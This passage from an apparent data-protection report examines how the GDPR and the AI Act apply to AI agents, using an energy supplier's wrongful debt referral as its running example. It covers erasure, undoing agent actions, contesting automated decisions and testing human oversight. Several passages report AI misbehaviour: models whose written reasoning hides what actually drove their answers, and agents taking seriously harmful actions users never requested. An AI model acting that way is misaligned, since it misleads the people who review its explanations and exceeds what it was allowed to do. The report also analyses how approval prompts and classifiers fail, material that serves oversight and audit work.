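The German authorities have partly accepted that this problem is real. In the DSK's *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), a resolution of 12 December 2025, they wrote that honouring the rights to rectification, erasure, restriction and objection could sometimes take disproportionate effort for technical reasons, for example if it meant completely retraining a large language model. They asked the EU legislator to examine how to reduce the resulting risks, or how to guarantee the rights in a "functionally equivalent" way, while maintaining the standard of protection.

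The resolution does not define what would count as equivalent. It also proposes requiring controllers to tell people explicitly when an AI system processes their data, since people cannot exercise a right over data they do not know about.

There is a reasonable case for the proposal. If each retraining run took months, a developer that received one valid request a day could never finish retraining. Developers may ignore a duty they cannot fulfil, and authorities will hesitate to enforce it. A tested safeguard that takes effect the next day would probably have helped the Norwegian man more than a right to a new model a year later. Clear conditions would also give authorities something to check.

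The argument against an exception is that the effort of removing personal data depends largely on the developer's own choices. A developer that collected personal data indiscriminately and made no preparations for removing them would need the most effort, and so would have the strongest claim to an exception. The most likely substitute for erasure is a filter, which the DSK had said only six months earlier was not erasure. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

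An exception for the weights of large models seems defensible if the developer has to show what it did in advance to make removal easier. The exception should not extend to agent memory, indexes or logs, which are much easier to correct. A supplier should not be able to claim disproportionate effort because its agent's notes are poorly organised. The safeguard would have to prevent the system from using the false information in decisions as well as from displaying it.

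The GDPR amendments are still under negotiation, so for now the existing rights apply in full.

### Can an agent's action be undone?

Correcting every copy of the arrears does not undo the referral. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's state from that of the outside world. Software can always roll back the agent's state by truncating its context to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse changes to the world.

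| Class | What is possible | Example at the energy supplier | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state exactly | Marking the account "with collectors" | Reset the status |
| Compensable | Offset the effect with a new action | Charging a late fee | Credit the fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing offsets the effect at a reasonable cost | Revealing her supposed debts to someone | Limit further harm, apologise or pay damages |

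An action can change class over time. While the referral waits in a queue, the supplier can remove it. After the agency has opened a file, the supplier can ask it to close the file. If the agency has phoned the customer at work and a colleague has overheard, no one can undo the disclosure.

The supplier therefore needs to know an action's class before the agent takes it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard way to declare the reversibility of tool calls, and it explicitly covers disclosure. MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, already includes hints that a tool is read-only or destructive. But its specification warns against relying on these hints unless they come from a trusted source, so the supplier should classify each tool itself.

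For reversible actions, developers use checkpoints, which are saved copies of a system's state that the software can restore. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt. Restoring the agent alone can be dangerous. If it goes back to a point before the referral, its context no longer shows that it sent the file, and it may send the file again. *Can You Undo It?* mentions ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to limit such repeats.

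Checkpoints can restore files and databases that the supplier controls, but not the collection agency's computers, where the supplier needs compensating actions instead. Agent developers have borrowed the "saga" pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. Each step has a matching compensating action, and if the process fails, the software carries out these actions in reverse order.

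Suppose the agent has marked the customer's account, charged a late fee, sent her file to the agency and emailed her. The supplier would first send a corrected email, then have the agency close the file, then credit the fee and finally reset the account. The customer would have two confusing emails and a credited fee on her bill, but would no longer owe anything.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems of this kind. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the work. STRATUS saves a checkpoint for each transaction and has a separate "undo agent" that can reverse the recorded steps. *POLAR* criticizes such systems because people can audit the rollback only after it has run. Its own method works out the reversing steps beforehand and rejects an action that scores too low on reversibility. An auditor of the energy supplier would also want the list of compensating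 actions in advance, to test each one on a dummy account and a dummy agency.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for repairing an agent's work after it has used a false memory. The method traces which claims, plans and tool calls depended on that memory, cancels those without independent support, and reruns only what the final answer needs. In 150 constructed cases from shopping, travel and customer support, the repaired agent gave the right answer 85.3% of the time. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, reached 77.3%.

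But the error came back in 26.6% of cases with the new method and 12.1% with the alternative, possibly because the new method keeps a step if a single unaffected source supports it. Chae and colleagues found that this rule leaves errors in conclusions that depend on several facts together. The recurrence rate may be the more important figure for the energy supplier, since a customer whose wrongful referral was reversed will not easily forgive a second one.

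The experiment measured corrected answers, and someone had to identify the false record first. Wang and colleagues state that their rollback cannot undo irreversible effects outside the system. So the results are only weak evidence that a supplier could repair the harm from a real referral.

### What does the law require after the fact?

The GDPR's remedies mostly concern the data. Under Articles 16 and 19, the supplier must correct the entry and tell the collection agency. It could hardly claim that telling the agency would involve disproportionate effort, because one message would be enough.

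If the customer asks, the supplier must also tell her who the recipients are. In January 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people who request access are normally entitled to the recipients' actual identities, so a phrase such as "service providers" would usually not be enough. To name the recipients, the supplier needs the log of disclosures that module 61 recommends.

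Telling the agency about the correction does not automatically stop it from collecting. If the agency is a controller, it has its own duty to keep accurate data, and it would be unwise to pursue a debt that its client says does not exist. But the GDPR contains no general right to have an action undone, and it does not expressly entitle the customer to have the late fee credited or to get back a payment plan she lost. Contract or consumer law may help her with these, and if Article 22 applies, she can contest the refusal.

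Article 82 adds a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. The customer has to show that there was a breach and that it caused her damage. In May 2023, in another case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a breach alone is not enough, but that the damage does not have to reach any threshold of seriousness. Any collection costs she paid because of the false entry would be material damage. Distress can also count if she can prove it.

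The supplier can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In April 2024, the Court ruled that a controller cannot escape liability just by blaming a mistake by someone acting under its authority. A supplier probably cannot escape it just by blaming its agent either. If the software company is a processor and is also liable for the damage, the customer can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then divide the cost.

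Compensation may be small because the Court treats Article 82 as a way to make good the damage, not to punish. In October 2024, it accepted that an apology can be enough for non-material damage if the earlier situation cannot be restored and the apology fully compensates the person. A customer who lost two nights' sleep over a debt collector's letter might decide a lawsuit is not worth the trouble.

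She would also have to show what the agent did, and the supplier holds most of the evidence. If the supplier deletes the log lines along with the false entry, she may be unable to prove that the agent used that entry. The supplier should add a correction to the log and restrict access to the old lines, at least until her claim is settled or expires.

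## Can a person contest what an agent decided?

The energy supplier could correct the customer's arrears entry and tell the collection agency, but still leave its refusal of a payment plan in place. To have that refusal reconsidered, she has to contest it, and the GDPR's main provision for that is Article 22.

### What Article 22 covers

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the EU divided Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

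The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A payment plan resembles credit because the supplier agrees to wait for its money, so the example supports the customer's case. Her case would be weaker if she could get the same plan by phoning the supplier the next day.

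Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The supplier may let its agent decide alone in only three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. The supplier would probably rely on the contract. But if its clerks decided on payment plans for years before it bought the agent, it will struggle to show that automation is necessary.

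If the supplier relies on the contract or on consent, paragraph 3 requires at least three safeguards. The customer must be able to get a person at the supplier to intervene, to state her point of view and to contest the decision. Stating her view lets her add facts the agent never had, such as a bank transfer that went to the wrong account. Contesting goes further and lets her argue that the supplier should change the result. If a national law authorises the decision instead, that law has to provide safeguards, and the Court expects them to include the same three.

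Under paragraph 4, these decisions also may not be based on health data or other especially sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Even then, the controller needs suitable safeguards. This limit is awkward for agents. A web form can leave out questions about health, but a customer asking an agent for more time to pay may well write that she has been ill. The model then processes that information along with her bill, and if it refuses her request, the supplier would find it hard to show that her illness played no part.

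### Will the article change?

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be structured as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have agreed with this objection. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the change.

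An April 2026 note on the second compromise, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains that the text keeps the prohibition but clarifies that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if it could have been made without relying on automation alone. This would remove the energy supplier's difficulty with its clerks. The customer would keep her right to contest the refusal, so the change would mainly affect whether the agent may decide alone.

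The member states agreed on their position in October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the European Parliament should have its own position in February, after which Parliament and the member states can start negotiating. The present Article 22 applies in the meantime.

### When a recommendation is already the decision

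In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked the agency to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

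The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have counted on getting a proper explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it did not decide on the loan, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's account that lenders refused applicants with a poor score in almost all cases. Whether a recommendation counts as a decision therefore depends on evidence about what people do with it.

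This matters if the energy supplier changes its agent so that it only recommends refusals and leaves the decision to a clerk. Suppose the agent recommends 1,000 refusals in a month and the clerks change three of them. That looks like strong reliance, so the recommendation could itself count as the decision. The supplier could reasonably reply that the agent may have been right 997 times. It could also reply that the gap that worried the Court arose between two companies, whereas here one company produces both the recommendation and the final answer and can explain both. The Court's broad reading of "decision" favours the customer, but the Court has not ruled on a case like hers.

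An agent also takes many steps, and it is not always obvious which one is the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An agent can run through all four in a few seconds without marking where one ends and the next begins.

| Step | Is it a decision under Article 22? | What the customer can do |
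|---|---|---|
| The agent notes that she is in arrears | Probably not, because it only records a supposed fact | Have the note corrected |
| It labels her an "unreliable payer" | Possibly, if refusals nearly always follow from the label | Contest the label |
| It refuses the plan | Probably, if the refusal is significant enough | Contest the refusal |
| It recommends a refusal to a clerk | Depends on how strongly the clerk relies on it | Contest it, or make an ordinary complaint |
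| It refers her to the collection agency | Probably, since she may face extra costs and pressure to pay | Contest the referral, though usually after it has gone out |

The table omits the hardest case because nothing visible happens in it. The agent might answer the customer's email with a friendly list of ways to pay that leaves out payment plans. This affects her as much as a refusal would, but she doesn't know there is anything to contest. An auditor could look for such cases by checking every request for a plan that ended with neither a plan nor a refusal.

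### Does an employee's click make it human?

In the SCHUFA case, nobody disputed that the scoring was automated, so the Court did not have to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. A Dutch court had dealt with that question earlier the same year.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam court of appeal ruled on three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It argued that its software only flagged suspected fraud and that specialised staff made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected this argument and described the human involvement as little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and nobody had talked to the drivers in person before deactivating their accounts.

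The appeal court also ordered the companies to explain automated decisions about allocating work and setting fares. One ride offered to another driver hardly matters, but a thousand can determine a driver's income. An agent that always puts one customer's emails last in the queue might have a similar cumulative effect.

The rulings do not bind courts outside the Netherlands, but their reasoning applies easily to the energy supplier. A clerk who approves forty referrals in a minute is in much the same position as Uber's staff. If the clerk opens the billing record, reads the customer's email and sometimes decides against the agent, the supplier has a good argument that a person decided. The appeal court counted the lack of evidence against Uber, so the supplier should expect to have to prove what its clerks did. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the Spanish authority's guidance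 on agents is similar in that whether Article 22 applies depends on the effects of the decision and on how meaningful the human intervention was.

If a clerk's click counts as a human decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the customer loses her right under the GDPR to have a person reconsider the decision. The only human review of her case took place without her knowledge or a chance to comment. This gives the supplier a reason to add a nominal reviewer to every decision. Authorities should therefore ask for evidence of the review before they accept that Article 22 does not apply.

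Drivers needed information to bring such cases. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers used GDPR access requests to defend their rights. The article describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which argues that the Commission's proposed changes would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

### What the supplier has to explain

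A customer can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the reason for it. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the information it provided suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the intervals behind those values. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same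 rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, and that they must be able to tell which of their data the decision used. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse a failure to explain it. For profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

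The sum at stake was small, which may encourage the energy customer. However, nobody had asked the Court whether the refusal was significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

Under this ruling, the supplier could not satisfy her by sending forty pages of agent logs or by writing that it considers "payment history and other factors". Two sentences might be enough, because they would tell her what to dispute: "We refused the plan because our records showed you two months in arrears. Without the arrears, we would have granted it."

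If the software company objects that the agent's instructions are a trade secret, the Court requires the controller to give the protected information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

### Can the model explain itself?

The Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually" applied. The easiest way to produce an explanation is to ask the model why it refused, and it will nearly always give a fluent and plausible answer, but that answer may not describe the procedure.

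In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a person reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

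Another Anthropic study from 2025 compared a model's account of its reasoning with measurements of its internal activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

All three models are now well behind the best ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would score. The problem remains, because nobody can tell from the account alone whether it is true in a particular case. The energy supplier's agent might write that it refused the plan because of the customer's arrears when the deciding factor was her remark about her illness. That would give her a wrong explanation and hide a possible breach of paragraph 4.

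A better method is for the supplier to test the explanation by rerunning the request with one detail changed. This also produces the kind of information the Court suggested for profiling. The supplier has to run each version several times because agents do not always give the same answer to the same request. If the agent refuses in 20 out of 20 runs with the arrears in the record and in 1 out of 20 without them, the arrears very probably made the difference. If the agent refuses just as often without them, the explanation is wrong.

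Changing one item at a time can also mislead. Suppose the customer's direct debit had failed as well and either problem was enough for a refusal. Removing only the arrears would not change the decision, and the supplier might conclude that the arrears did not matter. It would have to remove both, then each separately, which becomes laborious when an email contains a dozen facts. The company that rents out the model may also have replaced it. The supplier should therefore run these tests soon after a customer contests a decision, or secure access to the old version by contract.

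For a simple rule such as "refuse anyone two months behind", the supplier can avoid most of this by using a few lines of ordinary code, instead of the model, to make the decision. The agent could still read the email and collect the figures. The decision would still be automated, but the explanation of how the rule was applied would be exact. This is harder where the supplier wants the agent to weigh a customer's circumstances, which is presumably one reason for using a language model.

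### What a reviewer needs

Both the explanation and the review depend on records from the time of the decision. By the time the customer complains, the system has discarded the model's context, and a clerk may have corrected the billing record. A reviewer who looks only at the current data would see a customer without arrears and no reason for the refusal.

| Record | What it lets the reviewer find out |
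|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including the email and stored notes | Which facts the agent had, and which it lacked |
| The instructions in force and the version of the model | Whether the agent misapplied a rule or the rule was bad |
| Each tool call and its result | Whether a query failed or returned incomplete or false data |
| The agent's output and the actions that followed | What the supplier has to reverse |
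| What a human reviewer opened, decided and when | Whether a person really made the decision |

Darapaneni and colleagues call such a chain "decision–action lineage". Theirs runs from the source data to the effects of the action, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. Those entries matter to the energy customer if one sub-agent read her email and another refused the plan, because the mistake could be in the summary passed between them.

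As with other logs, the supplier has to restrict access to these records and delete them once nobody can contest the decision any more. Keeping only the final answer would protect privacy better but make a proper review impossible.

The reviewer also needs the power to change the result. The supplier's software must let the reviewer grant the plan, cancel the referral and ask the agency to close its file. The reviewer must also be allowed to depart from the standing instructions. If the reviewer may check only whether the customer was two months behind, the customer can win by proving that she wasn't, but not by arguing that two months is too strict for someone just out of hospital. Preferably, the clerk who approved the refusal should not decide the complaint.

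Article 22 doesn't expressly suspend a decision while someone contests it, so the collection agency could be calling the customer throughout the month the supplier has to respond. Restricting use of the disputed entry doesn't help if the data are correct and she objects to the rule. The supplier should therefore hold back the referral until the review is finished.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, in this case the energy supplier. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed areas, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision-making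 procedure and the main elements of the decision.

The main advance over the GDPR is that the decision need not be solely automated. If a clerk really made the decision, using the agent's recommendation, the customer could not rely on Article 22 but could still ask what part the agent had played. This weakens the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, because the supplier would have to give the customer an explanation with or without one.

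The right does not entitle her to have a person reconsider the decision or to have it changed, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. It also depends on the agent being high-risk, which is uncertain here. The EU did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the high-risk classification for the listed areas takes effect only in December 2027, so the article will probably be of little use to her before then.

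### Can contestation be a checklist?

A serious objection to requirements of this kind is that they miss the point of contestation. Contesting a decision means arguing about it, and nobody can list in advance which arguments should succeed. The customer might say that the supplier's faulty meter caused the large bill, or that a rule that suits most households is cruel to hers. A supplier could keep perfect records, appoint a qualified reviewer, answer every complaint within a week and still reject them all without serious thought. It would pass the audit, and the certificate might make its refusals harder to challenge.

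A target for successful complaints would not solve this. If the supplier had to overturn a tenth of its refusals, reviewers would probably overturn the easiest tenth, and the agent's developers could offset those reversals by having it refuse more people in the first place.

Courts face the same difficulty and still enforce rules of procedure. A right to be heard doesn't determine who wins, but someone who was never heard has not had a fair chance. The Amsterdam court found that Uber's review was symbolic without needing a theory of good judgement. It looked at whether Uber could show that the staff were qualified and whether anyone had spoken to the drivers, both of which an auditor can check.

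Auditors can also test results in cases where the right answer is known. They could put false arrears on a dummy account, wait for the refusal, contest it with proof of payment and see whether the reviewer overturns it. If a supplier fails this test, its customers have no working way to contest a decision, even if it has written procedures for doing so. The test cannot show whether the reviewer would listen to the customer just out of hospital, because reasonable people might disagree about what she should get.

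The reply is convincing for the conditions of a fair review and for plain mistakes such as the one in the energy customer's record. When someone disputes whether a rule is fair, a checklist can ensure that a person with authority receives the argument and gives reasons for the answer. The authorities and the courts still decide whether those reasons are good enough, and an audit report should not suggest that it has settled the question.

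## Do people who are given the power to intervene use it well?

The energy supplier could give a clerk the right records, the authority to overturn the agent's decisions and a working stop button, and the clerk might still approve the referral of a customer who owes nothing. An audit that checks only whether the controls exist would not reveal this mistake.

### Knowledge, authority, time and motivation

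*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), names four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to override the system, enough information to judge its decisions, the freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that suit the role. The EDPS adapted these from a paper by Sterz and colleagues, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), and says that organisations must also give reviewers enough time. It describes real cases in which something was missing:

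| Missing | What happened | A version at the energy supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence | The clerk doesn't know that the agent sometimes misreads payment dates |
| Authority | Advisers in Polish job centres could override a profiling system, but some managers discouraged or forbade it | The clerk may reverse a refusal but has to defend it to a manager |
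| Time | Social media moderators have seconds to judge each flagged item | The clerk has forty referrals to clear before lunch |
| Motivation | Australian welfare staff issued automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume | The clerk's bonus depends on how many debts go to collection |

In summer 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy spent a week working on human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that one working group called oversight effective only if it reduces the risk sufficiently. Another group noted that legal criteria alone cannot determine how much risk reduction is sufficient.

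Schloss Dagstuhl's press release *Lässt sich KI beaufsichtigen?* (2025) notes that agreeing with an AI system can take much less effort than writing a well-founded objection. The supplier would create this problem by letting a clerk approve a refusal with one click but requiring a form to reverse it. An auditor can check for this by doing both and comparing how long they take.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They argue that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They also point out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. If the supplier's agent is wrong three times in 1,000, the supplier's clerks will get little practice at finding its errors.

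### Experiments with wrong recommendations

The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their choices were significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS does not give the size of either effect.

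The second result is a warning for the supplier. Its agent might justify a refusal with "Customer is two months in arrears", a clear and short explanation that is false in the energy customer's case.

Work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), which the EDPS cites, suggests that well-designed explanations can also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. The two findings may be compatible if the effect of an explanation depends on how easily the reader can check it. A link from "two months in arrears" to the customer's payments would let the clerk find the mistake in a few seconds, whereas the sentence alone only repeats it.

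A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a problem with motivation in experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A clerk at the supplier might therefore be better at spotting errors that cost the supplier money than errors that cost a customer money.

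### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

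Testers rejected only 143 of the 1,053 commands that should have been blocked (13.6%). The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Adding a human reviewer behind the classifier would have stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, because the testers caught no more than that.

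Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product. The testers were also working on a practice project, where a mistake could not hurt them, and people may take more care with their own files. The decline within sessions is more worrying because the stakes were just as low at the start. But the testers who got through fifty requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would explain part of the decline.

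People pay more attention to some questions than to others. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them have probably just changed their minds, but they must at least have looked at the plan. A clerk may likewise give more thought to "Should we send this customer to debt collectors?" than to a series of requests to open the customer's file, read the balance and fill in a form.

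The way people review also changes over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

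The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code was reasonable. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. The change was also uneven, since 28% of the reviewers became less approving. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same collection of reviews, suggests that the average shift may be too small to show up in statistics on the words in reviewers' comments.

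Timestamps would also have been a misleading measure of care. The median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but Yu and colleagues think this was mostly because submissions spent longer in the queue. An auditor of the energy supplier should therefore measure how long a clerk has a case open rather than the age of the case.

### Why fewer approvals can mean better supervision

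If a clerk has six hours a day to review an agent's 720 requests, they can spend 30 seconds on each. If the software allows meter lookups and similar steps without asking, and asks only about the day's 36 refusals and referrals, the clerk can spend ten minutes on each, which is enough time to open the billing record.

Experienced users seem to make a similar trade. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble.

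That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the increase as slight. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17% happened because it was slow or doing too much. The figures also don't show how many mistakes users failed to interrupt.

Anthropic also has some evidence on harm, from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to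 live systems themselves.

The energy supplier should be careful about copying this. Anthropic's classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. A similar classifier tuned to allow ordinary referrals would probably allow the wrongful one too, because that referral differs from the others only in being based on a false entry. The supplier should therefore require approval for actions based on their consequences for the customer, even if the actions look routine.

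Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent is uncertain, but an agent that has no reason to doubt the arrears will not ask about them.

### Why is an emergency stop not enough?

A person who notices a problem still needs a suitable way to respond. Herrmann (2026) discusses this for workplace software design in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. He defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the process resumes. An intervention interface is the set of displays and controls that helps someone notice when a change is needed, make the change and end it.

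Herrmann gives the example of the brake assistant in trucks, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch it off at these points and then forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and signals when it is active again. He also argues that people avoid emergency stops because restarting can be slow and expensive, so they let a faulty process run or work around it.

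He grades interventions by the mental effort they take, mainly how much planning they need. For decisions about individual cases, the six levels could look like this at the energy supplier:

| Level | Intervention | At the energy supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject the decision for now, and resume after a deadline or when new information arrives | Hold her referral while the billing team checks the arrears |
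| 2 | Reject or change the decision in this case | Grant her the payment plan |
| 3 | Change data, a threshold or a rule for this case | Have the agent decide again with a limit of three months' arrears instead of two |
| 4 | Change a rule to explore its effect on this case | Rerun her request without the arrears and see whether the agent still refuses |
| 5 | Change a rule for certain future cases | Until April, send all requests about large winter bills to staff |
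| 6 | Change several connected cases and watch for side effects | Hold every referral that relies on the same faulty payment import, and check what happens to late fees |

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them. A clerk might well find it easier to send all winter bills to staff than to judge one difficult case. The levels are still useful for finding missing controls. For example, a supplier that offers only a stop button and a way to reverse single decisions provides no suitable control for a clerk who discovers that a payment import has damaged 300 accounts.

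Two of the levels need care when the decision affects someone outside the organisation. A truck's brake assistant should come back on by itself, but the hold on the customer's referral should end only when a clerk records a result. If it expires before anyone has checked the arrears, the agent will send her to debt collectors. Exploration is also riskier than in Herrmann's example, where a plant operator ignores a warning about a pump to see whether it really fails. The supplier should explore on a copy of the customer's case, with all outgoing actions switched off.

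Herrmann adds that a frequently repeated intervention is a sign that someone should change the system permanently. If clerks reverse the same kind of refusal every day, the supplier should rewrite the agent's instructions.

### What can an auditor measure?

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns many of the conditions into things an auditor can look for, including a maximum workload per shift, a record of every override, a measured average reaction time, and authority to halt the whole system without reprisals. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves and says it is not a formal compliance test.

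Some of these measures are hard to interpret on their own. An external audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk system in 95% of cases, which could mean either that officers trusted the system too much or that it was accurate. To tell the difference, the auditor needs cases with a known correct answer.

Planted errors can test how well reviewers catch problems. Airport security already does this with software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS checklist includes regularly planting anomalies and recording reviewers' accuracy and speed each time, provided that the exercise harms nobody.

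At the energy supplier, an auditor could add dummy customers with false arrears to the clerks' queue, and the software would block any referral of these customers that a clerk approved. Some of the dummy cases should come late in a long shift, because Anthropic's testers did worst then. The auditor should also include cases with errors in the customer's favour, such as a missed debt. If clerks catch 90% of the errors in the customer's favour but only 60% of the false arrears, they are probably protecting the supplier better than its customers.

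The auditor also has to count correct decisions that clerks reject, because a clerk who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Punishing individual clerks for misses would encourage them to reject everything. The EDPS recommends looking in the system for the cause of a failure. Here the cause could be the workload or the screen layout.

Small tests give only rough results. If clerks catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If they catch 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%. A supplier with few clerks would need to collect results over several months.

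Planted errors can test only for mistakes the auditor has thought of. Clerks may also learn to recognise dummy accounts, for example because those accounts have no history before last week. If the supplier plants errors only during the annual audit, clerks will be more alert that week than for the rest of the year. The test also misses every case the agent never shows to a clerk, such as the friendly reply that leaves out payment plans.

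Rejecting one dummy referral is also much easier than halting all referrals on a busy Monday when a manager objects. An auditor can run a drill but will struggle to reproduce that pressure. Better evidence may come from the log of past stops, if there have been any, and from what happened afterwards to the people who ordered them.

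## Which requirements could be written as checkable obligations for agents?

Before an auditor can plant errors to test whether the energy supplier's clerks catch them, someone has to specify what the supplier owes its customers. The twelve requirements below are drafts written for this report, and no authority has issued them. Each is based on the GDPR or the Standard Data Protection Model (SDM). Most of the time limits are proposals, because the law sets few besides the one-month limit for answering a request.

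All twelve depend on the inventory of an agent's actions and data that Nannini and colleagues recommend.

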